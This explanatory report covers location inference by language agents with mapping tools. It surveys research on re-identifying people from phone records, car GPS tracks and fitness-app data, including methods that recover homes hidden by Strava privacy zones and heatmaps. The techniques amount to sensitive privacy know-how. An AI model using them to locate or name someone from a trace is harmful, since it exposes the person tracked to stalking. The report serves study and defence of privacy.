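# Location inference by language agents with access to geographic information systems

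## What agents with mapping tools can do

A language agent is a language model that plans a task, calls outside tools and acts on what they return. Some of those tools belong to geographic information systems (GIS), which store, search and analyse data tied to places. An agent can use them to look up the address at a point on the map, list nearby businesses and calculate the driving time to another point. Location inference means using such steps to learn something about a person that is not in the coordinates themselves, such as a home address, a weekly routine or a name. The practice is older than language models, but it used to take a skilled analyst hours of manual work. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, argue that this effort was the real bottleneck and that agents remove it.

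### One request, followed through

In a hypothetical request, a user gives an agent three pairs of coordinates, each with a time, and asks, "Who is this?" The times are shortly after 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, 10:40 a.m. the same day, and early Thursday evening.

The model cannot answer from memory because its training did not link those coordinates to a person. It plans to find out what stands at each point and then consider who might have been at all of them. It calls a mapping tool with the first pair of coordinates. The tool returns a house number, street and town as text, which the software around the model adds to the model's input. The model then uses this result to choose its next step. An address at two in the morning suggests a home, so it checks the Tuesday daytime point, which lies on the grounds of a secondary school. The Thursday point is a sports hall. After three calls, the agent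 has inferred that somebody probably sleeps at the address, works or studies at the school and plays a sport on Thursdays, but it does not have a name. To get one, it would have to go beyond the mapping tool and search for people, and at that point it might continue, stop and report what it has found, or refuse.

Most engineers now use the word "agent" for a system that runs this cycle of planning, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison settled on a similar definition, a language model that uses tools in a bounded loop to achieve a goal. Google's developer guide *Grounding AI agents with real-world geospatial context using Maps Grounding Lite MCP* describes a harmless application of the same cycle, in which a travel planner reads a request for a day trip, calls tools for weather, places and routes, and writes an itinerary from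 the results.

Each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake can carry through to the end. *Geo-ReAct*, by Al Nazi, Shang and colleagues, describes how this can happen. A map database may store the same park both as an outline and as a single point. If an agent asks for the area of the point, the database returns zero without an error, and the agent continues with the wrong number. The paper's own agent, which has tools built for spatial questions, named the right place 62.5% and 51.9% of the time on two large sets of test questions, and got numerical answers right 69.8% and 88.8% of the time. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper Google model, so a current agent should do better. But a better model can't make up for missing evidence. The two o'clock point in the invented request could be a hotel, a night shift or a friend's sofa, and the agent's account would sound equally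 plausible whichever it was.

### Addresses, places and registers

Geocoding turns an address or place name into coordinates. Reverse geocoding does the reverse, and it was the agent's first call in the example. A point of interest is a map entry for somewhere people go, such as a shop, clinic, mosque or school, usually with a category and often with opening hours.

Registers contain information that maps lack. A building register records the type of building at an address, and whether it is a detached house or a block of forty flats matters a great deal when working out who lives there. Address directories and public residential registers link addresses to people's names. How much of this information the public can look up varies by country.

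Reverse geocoding can be inexact. Esri's *Geocoding tools*, a page on the GIS company's agent tools, describes the result as the nearest address, which may not be the building where the phone was. One version of TomTom's *Reverse Geocoding API* can label each result as an exact address, an estimate from the range of house numbers on that stretch of road, or only a street. The *Reverse Geocoding API* page for TomTom's newer map service gives a default search radius of ten kilometres, so in open country the address may belong to a distant house. Google's *Reverse geocode a location* says to expect several results for one point, ranging from a street address to the whole country. A careful agent would account for this uncertainty in its later inferences instead of treating the first result as the person's home address.

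### What the current tools return

Agents reach these services mostly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C because one standard replaces the custom code developers once wrote for every pairing of model and service. A company sets up an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools, takes the model's requests and translates the replies into a form the model can use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

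Google recently renamed Maps Grounding Lite, its set of mapping tools for agents, to Maps Experience agent tools. The older version had three tools. Google's *MCP Reference* now lists six, which cover places, places along a route, routes, weather, and converting names or map links into Google's place identifiers. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, a place search returns a written summary and, for each place, an identifier, coordinates, a credit line and links to its map page, reviews and photos. A route request returns a distance and a duration. None of the six is a dedicated reverse geocoder, but Google provides that function through a separate interface that developers can also connect to an agent.

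Mapbox, a map company that mainly serves software developers, offers agents a server that does reverse geocoding, describes what lies near a coordinate, and fetches opening hours, phone numbers and websites for points of interest. It can also fit a series of GPS points to the road network, which is equally useful to a delivery firm and to someone reconstructing one person's drive. TomTom's *Available tools* lists geocoding in both directions, searches for points of interest, routing and traffic incidents. MapQuest (2026) gave agents access to the same geocoding, routing and mapping interfaces that its business customers use, and the company says in its setup guide (2026) that connecting them takes under five minutes.

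These lookups cost too little for money to be an obstacle. Google's *Maps Experience agent tools* page lists the basic tier at $7 per 1,000 requests after the first 10,000 each month. At that rate, the three lookups in the invented request would cost about two cents. Google also caps most of the tools at 300 queries a minute per project, regardless of their purpose. Its extra conditions for these tools cover storing its map content, training models on it and crediting the source.

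None of the outputs that Google, Mapbox and TomTom document includes a resident's name. TomTom publishes a complete list of the fields in a reverse geocoding reply, which run from the country down to the house number and include access points such as the front door or parking area. There is no field for an occupant or owner. The names in these services belong to places and businesses, though a person who trades from home under their own name can be listed as a business. An agent with a street address can still look for the resident's name elsewhere if it has a web search tool, which is one of the most common tools for agents.

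### Three kinds of source

Public maps and registers hold facts about places, or facts about people that a government or directory has chosen to publish. A single answer from a map reveals almost nothing about anyone, so the risk comes from combining answers, as the agent did with the house, the school and the sports hall. Adding noise would not help, since a map with wrong addresses is useless. The owner of a register can restrict what it publishes, but a safeguard for the map has to act on the agent or on a record of what people asked the agent to do.

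Some mapping tools give agents aggregates, which are counts or averages over many people. According to TomTom (2026), its Traffic Analytics server, which it sells to road planners, lets an agent compare delays and queue lengths at junctions, minute by minute over the past two days, or congestion in an area over as much as a month. The agent writes database queries, the server runs them, and only the results go back to the model. Placer, which sells estimates of visits to shops and other sites, also has a connector for agents. Such data doesn't list individuals, but it can reveal information about one person if the group is small enough, as when a remote farmhouse has a count of one visitor on a given night. The data holder can refuse risky queries or make the answers slightly less precise and still give planners useful numbers.

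A trace is the time-stamped series of locations recorded for one person or device. Phone apps and commercial data brokers are a major source of traces. Thees and colleagues cite a broker file, obtained by journalists, with more than 50 billion location points from 12 million American smartphones. Penlink, whose customers include police agencies, sells products that search this kind of data. Slightly blurred counts don't help an investigator who wants one particular phone, so the possible safeguards are cruder: shifting or coarsening each point before release, or controlling who may search the data and logging their searches.

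In the hypothetical request, the user supplied the location trace and the agent consulted only public maps. Any protection on the original location data had either failed before the conversation began or never existed.

### Home, routine and identity

Three inferences recur in the research on location data. Home inference uses a location trace to find where a person lives. Home and work are the strongest examples of what this report calls anchors, places to which a person returns regularly. Routine inference identifies the places a person visits repeatedly and the usual hours of those visits. It needs more data because a single visit doesn't establish a habit, and it can reveal more than an address does when the regular stop is a clinic or a place of worship. Identity inference attaches a name to the trace.

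A location trace is unique in a dataset if no other trace in it passes through the same few places at the same times. Researchers call the share of people with unique traces the dataset's unicity, and it can be very high. A unique trace does not by itself reveal its owner's name, though people often confuse uniqueness with identification. Naming the owner requires re-identification, which means matching the trace with auxiliary information. Auxiliary information is anything the person doing the matching already knows or can look up elsewhere, such as a directory entry, a staff page, or the memory of having met a colleague at a certain café on a certain day.

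A searcher may be able to name someone from a single location point, even without a dataset in which that point is unique. For example, a point recorded at a detached house in the middle of the night may be enough if a public directory lists only one resident there. If a couple share the house and a surname, the searcher may find the right household but name the wrong person.

Once a trace has a name, every later point, including stops that played no part in the identification, belongs to what Thees and colleagues call a "movement diary" about that person.

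### Who asks, who answers and who is found

People may have good reasons to ask an agent for a location. Emergency callers often give a landmark or a local nickname when a dispatcher needs an address. *SentinelAI* (2026) describes an agent for American emergency services that draws on local place knowledge, queries public maps and uses the details of the incident to choose among candidate locations. It also reports how confident it is in its choice. *Plan2Map* (2026) describes an agent that reads British planning documents and finds the site each one concerns by looking up place names, roads and postcodes. It has to distinguish the site's address from those of the council and the architect, which appear in the same file. Journalists have linked commercial location traces to individuals, showing that data sold as anonymous was not anonymous. Removing agents' access to reverse geocoding would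 hamper much of this work but barely slow a determined stalker, who can paste coordinates into an ordinary map website.

The agent's provider, the company that runs the model, is usually the only party besides the user that can see the whole exchange, including both the coordinates and the question "who is this?", so it is best placed to judge the user's purpose. When someone runs a downloadable model on their own computer, no provider sees the exchange.

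The data holder, whether a map company, a register office or a broker, sees much less. Mapbox ties each request to a customer's account, but the request is only a pair of coordinates, so a lookup for a parcel delivery looks the same as one for a stalker. A broker or police data vendor, however, knows that its customer is searching for people and could demand a reason.

The person being located may have agreed, in an app's terms, to share their position with the app's maker, but they have no account with the agent's provider and no one notifies them of the search. Because they can't object themselves, they depend on one of the other parties to apply a rule on their behalf.

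## Phone records: how few points single a person out

Mobile phone operators keep a record of every call and text for billing. Each call detail record gives the time and the antenna used, which places the phone somewhere in the area that antenna serves. One customer's records, in time order, form a trace. Before sharing traces with researchers or planners, operators usually replace each name and number with a random code but leave the places and times unchanged. Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues (2019) judge this to be very mild protection in *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing*, a survey of almost two decades of research.

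The best-known evidence comes from *Unique in the Crowd*, which Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues published in 2013. They studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people in a small European country, with times given to the hour and places no finer than an antenna's coverage. Four of these places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people, according to *The Privacy Bounds of Human Mobility*, the MIT Media Lab's own summary of its study. Fiore and colleagues report that two were enough for about half. The researchers drew the points at random from each person's records, so the result doesn't depend on knowing a special place such as a home.

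Suppose someone remembers running into a colleague in four places over the past year, and the colleague used the phone each time. A search of the coded records for a trace containing all four points would usually return exactly one, and the rest of that trace would show the colleague's other movements over 15 months. A language agent could run this search, but it is a simple database filter that any analyst could have run in 2013.

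### How researchers measure unicity

Unicity, the share of people with unique traces, depends on how many points the searcher knows. To calculate it, pick a person from the dataset and draw p points at random from that person's trace, each point being a place and a time. Let A be the set of all traces in the dataset that contain those p points. A always includes the trace that the points came from. If it includes no other, the person is unique at p points. Repeating this for n people gives the unicity:

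ε_p = (number of people for whom A contains exactly one trace) / n

The 2013 result is therefore ε₄ = 0.95.

Checking everyone is often impractical. Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues (2018), in *There goes Wally*, had one day of network records from more than 30 million customers of a European operator, and comparing every trace with every other would have taken over 10¹⁵ comparisons. They instead drew points from a random 30,000 people and looked for matches among all 30 million. Researchers can safely sample the people they test, but sampling the population they search for matches would make each person look more distinctive.

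Rough arithmetic shows why so few points are enough to single a person out. Suppose 1 person in 500 shares any given place and hour. Among 1.5 million people, one known point leaves 3,000 matches. If the points are independent, only 1 in 500 of those 3,000 will also match a second point, leaving 6. A third point leaves an average of 0.012, so a stranger would match all three in only about one case in 80.

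Real points are not independent. A person whose phone is near home at ten on Monday night will probably be there at ten on Tuesday night, and so will the neighbours. Tuesday's point might therefore cut the 3,000 matches only by half, rather than to the 6 calculated by assuming independence. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, found this effect in simulations, which overestimated unicity when they scattered each person's places at random across the country instead of clustering them around neighbouring antennas. In their real records, ten places accounted for more than 85% of the activity in an average trace.

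Points also differ in how rare they are. Pyrgelis and colleagues found that points from quiet locations singled people out more often than points from busy ones, and points from working hours more often than points from the night. This is why half the people in the 2013 study were unique at two points, although the arithmetic leaves six matches, while 5% were still not unique at four. Points from the early morning were the least useful, since most people are at home then and their phones don't move. So the 2 a.m. point in the earlier invented request would do little to single out a trace, even though it was the point that revealed a home address.

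### Coarser places and times

An operator can round the times and merge neighbouring antennas before releasing the data, so that more people share each point. De Montjoye and colleagues found that unicity, the share of people whom a few points single out, falls only slowly as the data get coarser. According to the MIT Media Lab summary, even coarse datasets give little anonymity.

Later measurements mostly agree, with one important exception. With times precise to five minutes and places to 200 metres, four points singled out 95% of the people in the one-day dataset of Pyrgelis and colleagues. Enlarging the places to one-kilometre squares lowered the share only to 92%, while rounding the times to the hour lowered it to 35%. But a searcher can make up for coarse data by knowing more points, and ten hourly points singled out 81%. To reduce the share to 1% against ten known points, the researchers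 had to combine hourly times with squares 125 kilometres across, which are too coarse for planning bus routes.

Wang, Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on about a week of records from 2.16 million phone users in Shanghai (*De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories*). Five points at a resolution of one hour and one kilometre singled out over 75% of them. Lengthening the time slots from half an hour to four hours lowered unicity by 20%, and widening the squares from 250 metres to a kilometre lowered it by 26%. Hiding which city and dates the data cover may not help much either. *Breaking Anonymity at Scale* (2025) recovered both for YJMob100K, a dataset of 100,000 people's traces from Japan.

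### Whether a large population hides people

Critics replied that these studies were too small, since one and a half million people is a fraction of a large country's population. With enough people in the data, someone else should match the same points. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam made this argument about a study of 1.1 million credit card users, in which four purchases singled out 90%. El Emam estimated that in a dataset of about 20 million people, four points would single out as few as 1%.

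Farzanehfar and colleagues, who include the lead author of the 2013 study, measured unicity in random samples of increasing size from three months of call records covering one million people. With three points, unicity fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. With four points, it was still 98% among the full million.

They also tried El Emam's method on their own records. It assumes that everyone is either unique or identical to exactly one other person, so its estimate of unicity falls quickly as a dataset grows. From a sample of 200,000 people, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the measured figure was about 70%.

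The study's data did not cover a whole country, so its estimates for populations above a million come from a model. The model generates artificial traces from the layout of the antennas and three patterns in the real data: when in the week people use their phones, how unevenly they divide their time between places, and how many records each person leaves. By this estimate, four points would single out 93% of 60 million people.

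That number is less certain than the measurements. The model's estimate for 20 million people is about 99%, slightly above the 98% measured at one million, although unicity cannot rise as a dataset grows. When the researchers varied the model's inputs widely, its estimates for 20 million ranged from 43% upwards and averaged 88%. Even the lowest estimate is far above El Emam's 1%.

They also proved a lower bound that doesn't depend on the model. Adding people to a dataset can only reduce unicity, but each new person reduces it by less than the one before, because many of the people they match were already not unique. The curve of unicity against population therefore flattens as it falls, so a straight line that continues its slope at one million people must stay below it. With four points, that line drops by about 1.3 percentage points per additional million people and reaches 22% at 60 million.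 With five points, the measured curve is so flat that the line is still at 87% at 60 million.

The proof assumes that people's traces are independent, which is not true of couples or of coworkers who share a car. Farzanehfar and colleagues presume that such ties hardly matter in a large dataset. They compare the bound of 22% with the 5% re-identification risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

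Pyrgelis and colleagues found that four hourly points singled out 35% of people in a dataset of 30 million real people, which is the best evidence for the critics. The gap between that and 93% probably comes from the kind of record. Their data covered a single day and logged all network activity, about 279 events per phone, so it captured nearly everyone near a given place in a given hour. Three months of call records span more than 2,000 hours, and most people make no call in a given hour, so few others match the same points. A large population can therefore hide people in a short, coarse dataset but protects them poorly when the data follows them for months.

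### Why the Shenzhen figure is lower

In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2015) repeated the 2013 test on 34 days of call records from 4.57 million people in Shenzhen, a very dense Chinese city. Four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and with more points the share levelled off near 80%.

The main reason seems to be that many of the phones were rarely used for calls. Only 37% of the Shenzhen users made or received at least one call a day on average, compared with 80% in a similar American study, Zang and Bolot's *Anonymization Of Location Data Does Not Work* (2011). Some people may have owned several numbers and left one almost unused. A phone with three records in a month can't supply a fourth point, which would also explain why the curve stops rising. When Yin and colleagues looked only at frequent callers, they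 found almost no difference between the countries. The three places a person visited most singled out 49% of these callers in Shenzhen and 50% in the United States.

They also suspect that higher population density makes people harder to single out. Operators build more antennas in crowded districts, but these may not fully offset the larger number of people within reach of each one. The American figures don't consistently show this effect. Among frequent callers, the two most-visited places singled out 10% in Kansas City and 30% in San Francisco, which is far denser. More varied urban life may make people easier to tell apart, outweighing the effect of crowding.

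Rarely making calls probably no longer protects people as it did in 2011, when the operator collected these records. A smartphone contacts the network whenever it needs data, and calls and texts made up only about 1% of events in the records Pyrgelis and colleagues used.

Coarsening locations protected people better in Shenzhen than in most of the other tests. With four known points, merging antennas into 2.8-kilometre squares reduced the share of people singled out from 75% to 40%. With eight known points, the share fell only from 80% to 64%. The merging also distorted the counts of trips between districts that transport planners want from such data.

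### Home, work and other regular places

The known points so far have come from random moments. A searcher is more likely to know a person's anchors, such as home and work. The searcher doesn't need to know exactly when the person was at an anchor, and anchors stay useful until the person moves or changes jobs.

In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (2009), Golle and Partridge counted how many American workers share the same pair of home and work areas. They used census data on 103 million workers in 42 states. The Census Bureau had replaced the real records with synthetic ones that preserve the pattern of who lives and works where, and three versions of the synthetic data gave nearly identical results.

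| Area known for both home and work | Rough size | Workers sharing the pair (median) | Workers sharing the pair (most exposed 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census block | a city block in towns, larger in the country | 1 | 1 |
| Census tract | similar to a ZIP code | 21 | 1 |
| County | tens of kilometres | 34,980 | 92 or fewer |

At block level, the typical worker is the only person with their pair of home and work locations. At tract level, about one worker in 20 has a unique pair, and almost a quarter share theirs with no more than four others. County-level data protects nearly everyone. People who commute to a different area are easier to single out than those who work close to home, and 94% of the workers cross a tract boundary to get to work.

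The tract figures also show that where people live and where they work are far from independent. An average tract is home to 1,592 workers and the workplace of 1,954. If people chose jobs without regard to where they lived, about 0.03 people would be expected to share a given pair of average tracts. The actual median is 21 because people tend to work near home and some tracts contain very large workplaces.

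Zang and Bolot found the same pattern in actual phone records. They used more than 30 billion call records to rank the places from which each of 25 million Americans made calls. The top place is likely to be home, the second work, and the third perhaps a shop or a school. People were hard to single out from the top place alone. With two or three places, the results depended heavily on how precisely the searcher knew them. According to Fiore and colleagues, the top two ZIP codes singled out 5% of people. The top three places singled out half when each place was the area covered by one antenna site, and 85% when each was a sector, the part of that area covered by one side of the site.

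Adding one fact, whether a person called more than 20 different people in a month, raised unicity by about half on average. An employer, an ex-partner or a neighbour would often already know two of the places, and some would also know a fact like that.

### From a matching trace to a name

A person can lose privacy even when several traces match the known points. If five traces match and all five lead to the same clinic, a searcher learns that the person went there without knowing which trace is theirs. Fiore and colleagues describe a test on the Wi-Fi records of 150,000 people at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Three points left 35% of the records with more than one match, but in 40% of those cases the matching traces shared the same two most-visited places, so a searcher would still learn those places.

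Unicity usually makes the searcher's job look easier than it is. The test draws its points from the same trace it then looks for, so they match perfectly. Fiore and colleagues call this the searcher's best case and think it unlikely in practice. Someone who saw a colleague in a café at noon has no matching point if the colleague's phone made no call there or connected to an antenna across the river.

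Wang and colleagues tested seven published methods for matching location traces. They had the operator's traces from Shanghai, positions that 56,683 of the same people had sent to the social network Weibo, and a coded key showing which records belonged together. They ran the methods without the key, then used it to score the results. The best method scored only about 20%, on a scale that gives partial credit for ranking the right trace near the top. More than a third of the Weibo positions were over two kilometres from where the operator placed the phone in the same hour. Methods that Wang and colleagues designed to tolerate such errors did better, reaching about 40% according to Fiore and colleagues.

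Even these scores overstate a searcher's chances in one respect, because every Weibo user in the test was certain to be in the operator's data. On the other hand, the methods had to match thousands of people in bulk, while someone looking for one person can check the most likely candidates one at a time, or have an agent do it.

Even when unicity is high, someone must have the points needed to pick out a trace, and perhaps nobody has them for a person who posts nothing and meets few people. High unicity also does not supply a name. Golle and Partridge point out that a home and workplace that only one person shares do not identify that person if no directory connects the pair to them. In Switzerland, Thees and colleagues gave an agent the task of finding that connection.

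## Car and fitness tracks: finding homes and routines

To find a colleague in phone records, a searcher must already know a few of the colleague's whereabouts. A GPS track from a car, watch or running app can be searched without that knowledge. Its points are accurate to within metres and seconds apart, so it shows where each trip ended, and most people's trips eventually end at home.

In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, Krumm (2007) measured how often this identifies a person. Krumm, of Microsoft Research, lent GPS receivers to Microsoft employees and their adult relatives, who kept them on the dashboard for at least two weeks. The receivers logged a point about every six seconds and paused when the car stopped. The 172 drivers in the test had also given their names and home addresses, so Krumm could treat the tracks as anonymous, try to identify the drivers, and then check the answers.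 Volunteers were easy to find. In all, 219 people shared their tracks for a 1-in-100 chance of winning a $200 music player.

### Four rules for finding a home

Krumm tried four rules for picking out a home, each relying on a different habit.

| Rule | Habit it relies on | Median error | Correct addresses (of 172) | Correct names (of 172) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last destination | People usually end the day at home | 61 m | 22 | 8 |
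| Weighted median | People spend more time at home than anywhere else | 67 m | 20 | 9 |
| Largest cluster | More trips end at home than anywhere else | 67 m | 19 | 9 |
| Best time | People are more likely to be home at some hours than at others | 2,390 m | 6 | 2 |

The last-destination rule takes the median of the car's last stops each night, so one night at a friend's house has little effect on the estimated home location. The weighted median weights each point by the time until the next one, so a car parked from eight in the evening until eight in the morning adds twelve hours of weight to that spot. The largest-cluster rule counts how many trips ended close together, without using time.

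The best-time rule is the most sophisticated of the four, but it did far worse than the others. It learns from all the drivers when people tend to be at home, then checks where each driver was at those hours. To find those hours, Krumm used a reverse geocoder to turn each point into an address, then compared it with the driver's real address. Only 1.2% of the points matched. Krumm thought it extremely unlikely that the drivers spent so little time at home and concluded that the geocoder was usually returning the wrong address.

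### Two weak links between a track and a name

With an error of 60 metres, someone who knows the car can still find the home by driving down the street and looking for it. But a computer that has only the coordinates may pick a house three or four doors away. Krumm's best rule led to the right address for 13% of the drivers. To find names, Krumm sent the estimated home coordinates to a free online phone directory and took the nearest entry, which gave the right name for about 5% of the drivers.

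Imprecise reverse geocoding was one bottleneck. The software normally estimated a house number by spacing the numbers evenly between two street corners, which is inaccurate where plots differ in size or the numbering has gaps.

The other bottleneck was the directory. Even when Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, it gave the right name for only 33% of them. It had no entry for 43% and a different name for 11%, possibly because the driver had moved. The remaining 13% were in buildings with several households, where the location of a parked car isn't enough to identify the driver's flat.

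Nobody had designed either obstacle as a safeguard, and Krumm expected both to shrink as maps and directories improved. Some geocoders now return exact addresses. People also carry their phones indoors, while they may park their cars in a garage down the road. The 5% therefore measures what a simple program could do with free tools in 2007, on a small group of drivers connected to one company. An agent that can search several sources for a name, like the one in the Swiss experiment, isn't limited to the nearest directory entry.

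### How much blurring it took

Krumm then altered the tracks in three ways and counted how many home addresses the rules could still find, starting from 22 of 172.

Cloaking deleted every point inside a circle around the home. Krumm centred the circle on a random spot near the house so that nobody could locate the house by finding the centre of the gap. The best rule still found some addresses until the circle's radius reached two kilometres.

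Noise moved each point in a random direction by a random distance. Even with a standard deviation of five kilometres, three of the four rules found one address. Noise gives weak protection here because the errors are independent and the searcher can combine many nights. A median over 14 nights has about a third of the error of a single night, and a longer track would reduce it further.

Rounding moved each point to the nearest corner of a square grid. When the grid squares were five kilometres wide, enough to cover a small town, none of the four rules made a correct identification.

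These are large distortions, and Krumm warned that several location services could become unusable at that level of noise or rounding. The harm depends on the service, though. A company that measures traffic speeds can do without data from the last few hundred metres before people's homes. Noise or rounding would damage its data much more, because it could no longer tell which road a car was on.

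Requiring zero correct addresses is also a strict test, because a searcher who gets one address right out of 172 may be unable to tell which one it is. But Krumm pointed out that a better method could estimate how likely each answer is to be correct and pick out the most likely ones.

Recording fewer points can also help. Krumm cites an earlier study of 65 drivers around Detroit. The researchers found plausible homes for 85% of the drivers using one point a minute, and for 40% using one point every four minutes. They did not know where the drivers lived, so some of those homes may have been wrong.

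### Hidden zones in fitness apps

Fitness apps settled on a form of cloaking. On Strava, one of the largest, people record runs and rides and share the routes with friends or the public. A user who doesn't want to reveal an address can set a hidden zone around it, so that other people see the route only from where it leaves the zone. In 2016 Strava's zone was a circle centred exactly on the protected address, the design Krumm had avoided.

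Hassan, Hussain and Bates (2018), in *Analysis of Privacy Protections in Fitness Tracking Social Networks*, showed that hiding activity within a circle centred on a user's home can reveal the address. A route from home first appears on the map at the edge of the circle. Three such points determine the circle, and its centre is the address. Strava made the circle easier to identify by offering only five radii, from an eighth to five eighths of a mile.

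The researchers, at the University of Illinois, collected almost 21 million public activities that nearly three million people had posted in May 2016. About 432,000 of these people used hidden zones. To test their method, they took users without zones, found the places where each user repeatedly started or finished activities, and hid everything within a quarter of a mile of them. The method recovered 96.6% of those places.

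On the real zones, it produced an answer for 84% of the users and for 95.1% of those with at least three protected activities. The researchers had no true addresses to check these answers against, so the 96.6% is the better evidence that the method works.

They also tested three repairs on artificial zones:

- Larger circles reduced the success rate from 99% at the smallest size to 46% at the largest. This was mostly because the large circles swallowed whole activities, which leaves a runner with nothing to share.
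- Cutting each route short by an extra random amount worked better. With a quarter-mile zone, removing up to 40 metres more lowered the success rate from 96% to 32%. Removing up to 200 metres more kept it at 15% or below for every size of zone.
- Moving the centre of the circle away from the address helped less. People tend to be heading for home when they enter the zone, so the researchers extended each route in a straight line and looked for where the lines crossed. This put them within 50 metres of the address in 36% to 45% of cases, against 6% or less for a random guess.

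The random cuts looked strongest, but the researchers had tried only a simple adjustment against them and expected that a searcher could do better.

Strava randomly moved the centre of every new privacy zone, let users request another random placement, and limited bulk downloads of activities. Garmin Connect began cutting routes at random points and let users drag the zone off-centre.

### Why published distances give the start away

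Four years later, *A Run a Day Won't Keep the Hacker Away* (Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) showed how to break the improved zones with a different clue, the recorded distance. The apps hid part of the route on the map but still counted the distance from the true starting point.

Suppose a runner's visible route begins at a corner north of the hidden address, with 300 metres already covered. If the runner took the shortest way there, the run started at one of the few spots on the street map that are 300 metres from that corner by road. Another run becomes visible on the east side after 250 metres, which also leaves only a few possible starting points. Often only one stretch of street fits both runs. Moving the circle that hides the address doesn't prevent this, because the calculation uses distances along streets and doesn't need the circle's centre.

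The team at KU Leuven in Belgium collected 1.4 million activities from 4,000 Strava users. As in the Illinois study, they built 4,689 artificial zones around places where people repeatedly started or finished activities, and moved each zone's centre at random, as Strava did. The method found 85% of the places inside zones with a 200-metre radius, 55% at one kilometre, and 39% at 1,600 metres, the largest radius Strava offered. About two thirds of the real zones in their data had a radius of 400 metres or less.

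The method could propose several spots, and the researchers counted a success if any of them lay within 23 metres of the right one. In the smallest zones it typically ruled out 92% of the possible spots, with a typical error of 15 metres. That error is much smaller than Krumm's with complete car tracks, although the Belgian team measured from an estimated starting point on the street rather than from an address the user had given.

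The street network mattered more than the number of runs. After the first few runs down the same street, more runs add little. The method worked best where streets were sparse and the person left home in several directions. In a dense grid, many spots lie at the same distance from a given corner, and people have more chances to take a detour.

Rounding the published distances was the most effective fix that kept them visible. Even slight rounding lowered the method's success rate a good deal, and the method failed completely once distances were rounded to about the nearest 500 metres, an error of at most 250 metres. Adding random noise to each distance left the success rate unchanged because the errors average out over many runs. Noise had failed in Krumm's test for the same reason. Rounding gives nearly the same error every time someone runs the same route, so more runs don't cancel it.

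An app can also leave the hidden stretch out of the total. Relive did this, and it was the only one of six apps with hidden zones that the method could not break. But people use these apps to compare exact distances and times, and Relive's users lose credit for part of every run.

One of Strava's earlier fixes may even have helped a searcher. Each time a user requests a new random zone, their past routes become visible at new points, which gives the searcher more distances to use.

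By 2022 Strava also let people hide a set distance at the start and end of every activity, wherever it took place. Dhondt and colleagues judged that this makes a privacy zone harder to recognise but leaves the distances as revealing as before. They reported the problem to the companies. It was still largely unresolved shortly before two of the researchers presented the work at the security conference Black Hat Asia, according to SoS-VO's *Popular Fitness Apps Leak Location Data Even When Users Set Privacy Zones*.

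### Strava's public heatmap

Strava also publishes a heatmap, which combines the routes of all participating users and shows the busiest paths as the brightest lines. It doesn't include names or separate tracks.

In January 2018 a student at the Australian National University noticed that the heatmap showed military bases. The map combined data from 27 million users, and in a city one soldier's run would be hidden among thousands of others. But very few people recorded runs around remote bases, and almost all of them may have been soldiers, so the bright lines on the map traced the outlines of bases and the routes of patrols.

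The heatmap did not identify the soldiers, but Hassan and colleagues warned that a separate flaw let outsiders see which Strava accounts had been active in an area, and that the same people might also post runs from their homes. A hidden zone would then be the last protection for the home address. In their 2016 data, only 1 of 13 users at Kandahar airfield in Afghanistan and 1 of 7 at the British intelligence agency GCHQ had a hidden zone. Childs, Nolting and Das (2023) note in *Heat Marks the Spot* that governments, rather than Strava, dealt with the exposure by restricting fitness apps on bases.

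Childs and colleagues, at North Carolina State University, asked whether the heatmap could expose an ordinary person's home in the same way. In a small town with one keen runner, a bright line may turn off the road and stop at a front door. They searched heatmap images of Arkansas, Ohio and North Carolina for such lines and flagged 143,799 spots. Separately, they matched 11,165 Strava users to public voter records, which gave them home addresses to check against.

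For 31.7% of these users, the home was within 100 metres of a flagged spot. Among users with at least 308 activities, the average in the sample, the share was 37.5%. The researchers checked 20 of the matches by hand and found a clear line at 17. A neighbour had produced the flagged spot in one of the other three.

A town may have dozens of flagged spots, and nothing on the heatmap shows which belongs to whom, so these percentages don't mean that the researchers could point to the right house for a third of the users. In 262 of the 638 towns and cities, there are at most 20 flagged spots, but someone who visited them all would still usually not find the person. The study also gives no comparable figure for people who don't use Strava. The flagged spots lie where people live, so a fair number of other homes must be within 100 metres of one by chance, even though circles of that radius around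 all the spots would cover only about 1% of the three states. The evidence is strongest for the case the researchers first checked by hand, in which a town has one very active user and one bright line to a house.

Hidden zones don't keep data out of the heatmap, because Strava announced in August 2022 that it would use data from inside the zones in its aggregates. Childs and colleagues point out that even people with private accounts can contribute to the heatmap. They suggest that Strava apply the zones to the heatmap, erase the stretch between each house and the road, or show a path only if a minimum number of people have used it. Requiring a minimum would address the cause of both the military and the domestic exposures, but it would also remove some quiet trails that people use the map to discover.

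In the university's news release, Anupam Das, one of the researchers, explains that users can also protect themselves with a privacy setting that removes their routes from the heatmap altogether (Shipman, 2023). Strava includes users' routes by default.

### What places and times reveal about a routine

Besides revealing a home address, a track can show how someone spends the week, if a searcher can work out what each stop was for. *Where you go is who you are* (Wiedemann, Kounadi and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a computer can infer the purpose of a stop from coordinates and times alone. The study left out home and work, because simple rules already find those, and focused on places such as restaurants, shops, bars, schools and places of worship.

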